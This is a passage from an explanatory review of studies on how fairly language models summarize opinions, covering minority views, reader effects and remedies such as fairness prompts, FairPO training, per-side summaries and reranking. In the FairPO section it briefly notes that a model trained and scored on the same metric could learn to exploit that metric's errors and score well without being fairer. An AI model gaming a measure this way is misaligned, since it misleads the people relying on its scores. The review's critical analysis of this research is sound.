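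The baseline still helps in interpreting the scores. GPT-3.5 matched random selection on political news with a score of 0.078, but did worse than random selection on political tweets despite a better score of 0.044.

### Minority opinions in public deliberation

Governments and citizens' assemblies sometimes need to summarize hundreds or thousands of public comments. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, revised March 2026), Zhu and colleagues tested 18 models on this task, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

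Researchers asked people in the United States ten questions on subjects such as tipping, health insurance and refugees, and collected 300 opinions on each. Five models then produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

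The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model as an automatic judge, which then scored summaries by all 18 models. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model they compared it with reached about 0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, overall scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that.

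To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on whether US tariffs would help or harm the country and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were less representative of those who answered yes. The gap in the judge's scores was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differ by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in representativeness.

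The researchers also identified minority opinions statistically. A program converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and picked the most unusual tenth of each group. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 for the same number of opinions picked at random, so the size of the minority group does not explain the result. The pattern held across all ten original questions, with an average gap of 0.036 compared with 0.001 for random groups.

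Of the people who either felt they were in the minority or were identified by the program as holding a minority opinion, fewer than 10 percent were in both groups. One person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. The program picked out an opinion from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha and who did not claim to hold a minority view.

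Lower scores for statistically unusual opinions are almost built into the method. The program selects these opinions because they differ from the others, and a short summary of 1,000 opinions can't mention kombucha without leaving out something more common. The judge may also be less accurate on unusual text, which the random control would not reveal.

The gap for people who described themselves as a minority is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on how unusual their wording was. But Zhu and colleagues note that these people often wrote with less confidence or clarity, and vague opinions are hard to represent well. The study shows a consistent gap in the judge's scores, but it does not show that the models discount views because few people hold them.

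The researchers also tested whether opinions near the start of the input had an advantage, and found no consistent effect of position with GPT-5 mini or a Qwen3 model. But the revised paper still mentions order bias in its list of contributions, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the study as evidence that summaries are sensitive to input order. The revised results do not support that claim. Huang and colleagues tried four orders of news articles and found no significant effect on fairness either.

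### Newer models and summaries in use

The newest models in these fairness tests date from 2025, and most of the detailed evidence concerns older ones. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but studied how models sort comments rather than how fairly they summarize them. They gave four models 1,260 real comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits.

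The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with average accuracies of 93 to 96 percent. They differed much more on what the comments were about. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each produced more than 230 themes on average, while Mistral Medium produced 137. Theme labels from two different models overlapped by an average of 3 percent, compared with 13 percent for the same model under different prompts. Some of this difference arises because two models can give the same theme different names. But the low overlap suggests that even when a summary balances supporters and opponents correctly, which of their arguments it includes could depend on the model.

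There is little evidence on summaries in commercial use. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a manual check of a product-review system before its release. The checkers compared summaries of 341 products with about 50,000 customer reviews and found no errors in 84 percent of the summaries. The rest left out aspects of the product or misstated customers' sentiment. The published counts account for only 333 of the 341 summaries. The check did not compare groups of customers, so its results don't show whether the errors favoured satisfied or dissatisfied buyers.

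### Effects on readers

These tests all assess the text of a summary, either with a program or by asking people to judge it, but they don't measure whether readers form a false idea of what the original speakers thought.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 278 readers. Participants saw an Amazon product description, then an AI summary and customer reviews in either order. At each stage they reported how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Their opinions generally moved toward the summary's, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Summaries also had more influence when people read them before the reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

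The researchers changed the tone of real summaries, for example by replacing praise for a camera's fast autofocus with a complaint that it was slow. That is a far bigger change than the imbalance of one or two points that Li and colleagues measured, so the experiment can't show whether such small imbalances matter to shoppers.

Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Govers and colleagues, which found that AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarized threads as balanced. A summary that gives two sides equal space could have this effect and still score perfectly on equal fairness.

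## Attempts to make summaries fairer

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways to make GPT-3.5's summaries fairer without retraining it: raising the temperature, fixing the number of sentences, and adding an instruction about fairness. They scored the results by word matching.

### Temperature and length

At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less likely one. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at 0 in the main benchmark. When they raised the temperature in steps to 1 on the Claritin tweets, both the share of unfair summaries (BUR) and the average shortfall (UER) fell. They attribute this to more varied output. But higher temperatures also produce more words that don't occur in the source, which word matching can't attribute to any group, so part of the improvement may come from how fairness was measured.

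McKeown and colleagues also asked for summaries of one, three or five sentences. Three-sentence summaries were the fairest and one-sentence summaries the least fair. A single sentence has little room for two groups, but it is less obvious why five sentences should be less fair than three.

To see whether these changes hurt quality, annotators rated 20 Claritin summaries, apparently for each setting, on scales from 1 to 5. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered coherence from 4.3 to 3.7 and readability from 4.4 to 4.1. Three-sentence summaries scored 4.6 on both, higher than summaries of unrestricted length, but five-sentence summaries scored only 2.9 on readability. Eleven of the 20 three-sentence summaries contained a factual error, compared with eight of the unrestricted ones, a difference too small to mean much. Of the three remedies, only asking for three sentences didn't make the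 summaries harder to follow.

### Telling the model to be fair

For the third remedy, Zhang and colleagues added the groups' percentages to the prompt. If men wrote 70 percent of the tweets, the prompt includes that figure and an instruction to "ensure the length of the male review in the summary is still" 70 percent of the total. The user therefore has to know the groups and their shares in advance. The tweets are not labelled by group, so the model has to guess which ones men wrote.

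The table shows the percentage of unfair summaries with and without the instruction.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with instruction | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 51.11 | 47.48 | 47.04 | 45.26 |
| US Election | 72.67 | 67.04 | 60.07 | 68.44 |
| Yelp | 21.80 | 21.73 | 21.80 | 23.13 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the instruction significantly improves fairness. For GPT-3.5 on the election tweets, it turned a net 76 of 1,350 summaries from unfair to fair. On Yelp, the improvement was one summary in 1,500.

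SOF, which measures how unevenly shortfalls are spread across groups, rose on all three datasets. The published jump on Claritin may be due to a misplaced decimal point, but SOF also nearly doubled on the election tweets, from 0.54 to 1.03. Fewer summaries of those tweets failed, but the remaining shortfalls fell more heavily on some political groups than on others.

With Llama 2 13B, the instruction made summaries of the election tweets and Yelp reviews less fair. The researchers suspect the model was not good enough at following instructions. Some of its summaries contained stray sentences about how fair the summary would be. GPT-3.5 did better with the instruction, but in the check of 20 summaries, their coherence still fell from 4.3 to 3.8.

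### Prompts that ask less of the user

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, object that most people never change a model's default settings and rarely know how opinions are distributed in the source. They instead prompt the model to determine how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, and then to write a balanced summary that reflects those frequencies. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about a probability of 0.3. The user still has to name the groups but doesn't need to know what share of the reviews each one makes up.

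They tested five models on sets of 30 political tweets or eight Amazon reviews, some split evenly and some 75/25. The effects were small and mixed. In one set of results, adding the count to a plain prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's unfair rate by 1.4 points but raised GPT-4o's by 1.3 and Llama 3 8B's by 5.0. Combining the count with an instruction to think step by step worked better, lowering GPT-4o-mini's rate by 3.7 points from 55.2, though about half the summaries still failed the test.

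In their 2026 study of political news, Huang and colleagues tested four prompts. One gave the publisher and political leaning of every article, which the 2024 instruction had left out, and asked for proportional representation. It lowered the summaries' word overlap with the sources more than the other three did. A list of guidelines, such as covering several viewpoints and not adding opinions, produced the most consistent results, but no prompt worked equally well for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

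In all three families, the prompts also led the summaries to include fewer of the people, organisations and places named in the articles. Coverage of these names was already low, at 8 to 10 percent for the models tested, so a summary could become more balanced between left and right while leaving out more of the people involved.

Huang and colleagues also tried selecting among summaries instead of instructing the models. Each model in a family summarized the articles, and the largest model compared the summaries in pairs and picked the fairest. This narrowed the gap between the most and least represented political leanings for Llama but made little difference for Qwen. For Gemma, it improved ratio fairness but worsened the other scores.

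### Training for fairness

A model that has learned to write balanced summaries would not need special prompts. Haoyuan Li, Rui Zhang and Snigdha Chaturvedi propose a training method called FairPO in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*. It is a form of preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Here a program does the judging, using Equal Coverage, the measure of whether a summary is equally likely to cover documents from each group. The pairs come about as follows:

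1. The model summarizes a set of documents, and the program finds the groups that the summary covers most and least.
2. The program removes about a tenth of the documents, all from the most covered group, and the model summarizes the rest. It repeats this with the least covered group, which makes three summaries in total.
3. The program scores all three. The summary with the best Equal Coverage becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected example.
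4. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred summary and less likely to write the rejected one.

Removing documents changes the balance of the input, so the three summaries differ more in fairness than three summaries of the same input would. Without this step, Equal Coverage was worse for all three models the researchers trained.

These pairs teach the model to balance each summary, but small leftover biases could still add up if they all favour the same group. FairPO therefore keeps a running estimate of how strongly recent training summaries have overrepresented (O) and underrepresented (U) each group. For a preferred summary, each group contributes the weight

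w = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

where C is how far the summary favours the group, with a negative value if it disfavours it, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the weights react. Suppose negative reviews have lost out twice as much as they have gained, so O/U is one half. A preferred summary that favours them with C/τ = 1 gets a weight of 1.33, and one that disfavours them equally gets 0.67. The final weight is the average over all groups. Rejected summaries get the reverse treatment, so the model learns most from the examples that counteract its usual tilt.

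Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi trained three small models on Amazon reviews and two sets of political tweets, using 1,000 groups of documents from each dataset. They compared FairPO with several other methods, including the prompting method from the 2024 paper. The table gives average scores over the three datasets in percentage points. Lower scores are fairer on both measures. Coverage Parity measures consistent bias across many summaries.

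| Model | Equal Coverage: original | Prompting | FairPO | Coverage Parity: original | Prompting | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced consistent bias across summaries much more than imbalance within single summaries. For Llama, the Coverage Parity score, which measures the first, fell by 62 percent, while the Equal Coverage score, which measures the second, fell by 12 percent. Prompting also helped, and on tweets for or against a person or idea, it left Llama and Mistral with less consistent bias than FairPO did.

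Prompting and FairPO differed more in the quality of their summaries. The researchers had another language model, Prometheus 2, compare summaries from before and after each change. Gemma's prompted summaries lost far more comparisons than they won, with a gap of 51 percentage points for factual accuracy and 43 for fluency. Llama's gaps were 24 and 15 points, while Mistral's were small. FairPO's summaries won slightly more often than they lost on every criterion for all three models. So the 2024 instruction can make summaries fairer but considerably reduce their quality, to a degree that depends on the model.

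As with much automatic training, the evidence for FairPO is weaker because the same measure selects the training examples and scores the main test. The test documents are new, but if the measure is wrong about what a summary covers, a model can learn to exploit those errors and score well without being fairer.

A small human check only partly addresses this. Three annotators per pair compared 30 pairs of Amazon summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 cases and those from standard preference tuning fairer in 9. The check did not include the untrained model or the prompting method, so it doesn't measure how much training helps overall. As in the earlier human test of Equal Coverage, a sign test does not confirm the researchers' reported significance (p is about 0.12), and the instructions told the annotators what to count as fair.

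With FairPO, users don't have to describe the groups each time, but its developers need labelled documents to train it. They trained it on one kind of text at a time and leave open whether a single model could learn to be fair across reviews, tweets and other texts.

### A separate summary for each side

McKeown's group at Columbia took a different approach, giving the left and the right separate summaries so that they don't compete for space in a single text. Deas and McKeown built a dataset called PoliSum to test how well models can write these summaries. It comes from The Flip Side, a publication that collects passages by commentators on a divisive issue and sums up each side in a short sentence. PoliSum contains 907 issues, with about ten passages and two human-written summaries for each. The model receives all the passages mixed together, without labels, and must summarize the left's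 view and the right's view separately.

Deas and McKeown aim to reduce polarization. They cite research in which exposure to other people's political views eased it, and argue that accurate summaries could provide such exposure. They tested the summaries but not their effect on readers.

Six political science students rated 80 summaries from each of three models, along with the human-written ones. They judged, for example, whether a summary correctly conveyed the side's position and how strongly the side held it, and whether the passages supported the reasoning given. GPT-4o did best and beat the human-written summaries on every criterion. The widest gap was in reasoning, at 2.9 against 1.8, but GPT-4o's summaries were twice as long. A 20-word sentence has little room for reasons, so the ratings don't show that GPT-4o understood the arguments better than The Flip Side's editors.

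All eleven models took more of their wording from the first passage than from later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this least, but still more than the human writers. Huang and colleagues found no order effect in their news study, but they varied which political side came first and compared fairness scores, while Deas and McKeown traced wording to individual passages. The results are compatible because borrowing from the first passage can displace other arguments from the same side without changing the balance between sides.

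Deas and McKeown also found signs of political bias in the automatic scores. BLEURT and BERTScore, which compare a summary with a reference, were higher for left-leaning summaries from most models. AlignScore and SummaC, which check a summary against its sources, were higher for right-leaning ones. GPT-4o's average AlignScore, for example, was 41.0 for the left and 51.8 for the right. In one pair of summaries about Attorney General William Barr, the left-leaning one scored 0.8 out of 100 and the right-leaning one 94.4, though the researchers noticed no errors in either. They selected that pair as an illustration, and the models may really have been somewhat less accurate about the left. But ROUGE, which only counts shared words, showed few such differences, so the neural networks behind the other scores are a plausible cause.

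### Choosing and training on the best summaries

Because the reliability of the scores was in doubt, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) first tested them in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. Annotators marked the main arguments in 50 PoliSum articles, and the researchers used those arguments to build 370 summaries of known quality. Some left out arguments. Others included arguments from the opposing side or stated the opposite of what the article argued. Coverage is the share of an article's key points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that the article supports. If an article makes four points and a summary includes two of them plus one the article doesn't support, its coverage is 0.5 and its faithfulness is 0.67.

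For coverage, scores from a language model prompted to grade summaries had the highest correlation with the true values, at 0.71. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.65 for AlignScore and 0.71 for a prompted grader. The recall version of BERTScore identified the summary with better coverage in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 74 percent for the prompted grader, so Ri and colleagues' conclusion that older scores underperform is only partly true.

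They then used prompted graders to improve the output of Llama 3.1 8B. In the simpler method, called reranking, the model writes nine summaries and the grader keeps the best. The second method trains the model over ten rounds, using summaries the grader judged better as preferred examples and worse ones as rejected examples. Annotators compared the results with those of a plain prompt.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Key points included | Key points omitted | Unsupported points |
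|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Training on the best | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Training gave the best results on every measure, but the trained model still omits 2.5 key points on average and includes only 1.7. Some omission is unavoidable because the published examples are single sentences. More than a quarter of what the model attributes to a side also lacks support in the articles. The advantage of training over keeping the best of nine summaries is uncertain, because it is only 0.18 key points per summary, while the number included typically varies by about 0.9 from one summary to the next.

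Two popular alternatives did less well. In one, several copies of the model debated and revised their answers, and in the other, a single model criticized and rewrote its own answers. Both raised coverage only slightly in the human evaluation. In automatic tests, more rounds of revision improved coverage but not faithfulness.

Those automatic tests measure faithfulness with AlignScore, which Deas and McKeown had months earlier suspected of favouring the right. The main comparison of scores pools summaries of both sides, so it can't show whether AlignScore is equally accurate for each. The problem is limited, because Ri and colleagues used a different grader to select summaries and training examples, and the human results are in the same direction as the automatic ones.

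Separate summaries also leave part of the fairness problem unsolved. Someone has to decide what the sides are, which is easier for two political camps than for ten speakers in court. People on the same side also disagree, so a summary of "the left" can overlook a minority within it, just as a general summary can.

### Balancing opinions before writing

Two approaches from 2026 take decisions about balance away from the model that writes the summary. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, a program classifies the opinions and draws a small sample from the different categories. The model summarizes only this sample, which limits the weight of the majority and leaves less text to process. The evaluation focuses on topic coverage, similarity of meaning and the number of tokens, so it offers little evidence on whether groups of speakers are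 represented fairly.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) goes further and combines the opinions by a formal rule. A model reads film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and records each critic's verdict on seven aspects, including plot, performances and pacing. A program then looks for the set of verdicts that differs least from the critics' verdicts overall, and a language model then turns the result into prose.

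Aghaebe and colleagues compared the formal rule with a prompt that asks the model to fuse the reviews itself. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries from 1 to 10. For coverage of opinions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.5 with the fusion prompt and 6.9 with the formal rule, while Qwen3 14B scored about 7.1 or 7.2 with either. GPT-5 scored 7.0 with the fusion prompt. The researchers conclude that a formal rule can make up for a weaker model.

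In every test of the formal rule, however, a much larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, extracted the verdicts from the reviews, and the small Llama model only wrote up the result. The small model's improvement may be due as much to the larger model's extraction as to the rule.

The rule may also protect minorities less than its authors suggest when they present it as an alternative to majority voting. If each verdict is either positive or negative and the program simply adds up the disagreements, the set of verdicts with the fewest disagreements is the majority's view on each aspect. When five critics like the plot and three don't, calling it good produces three disagreements and calling it bad produces five, so the three critics' view would be dropped before the language model starts writing.
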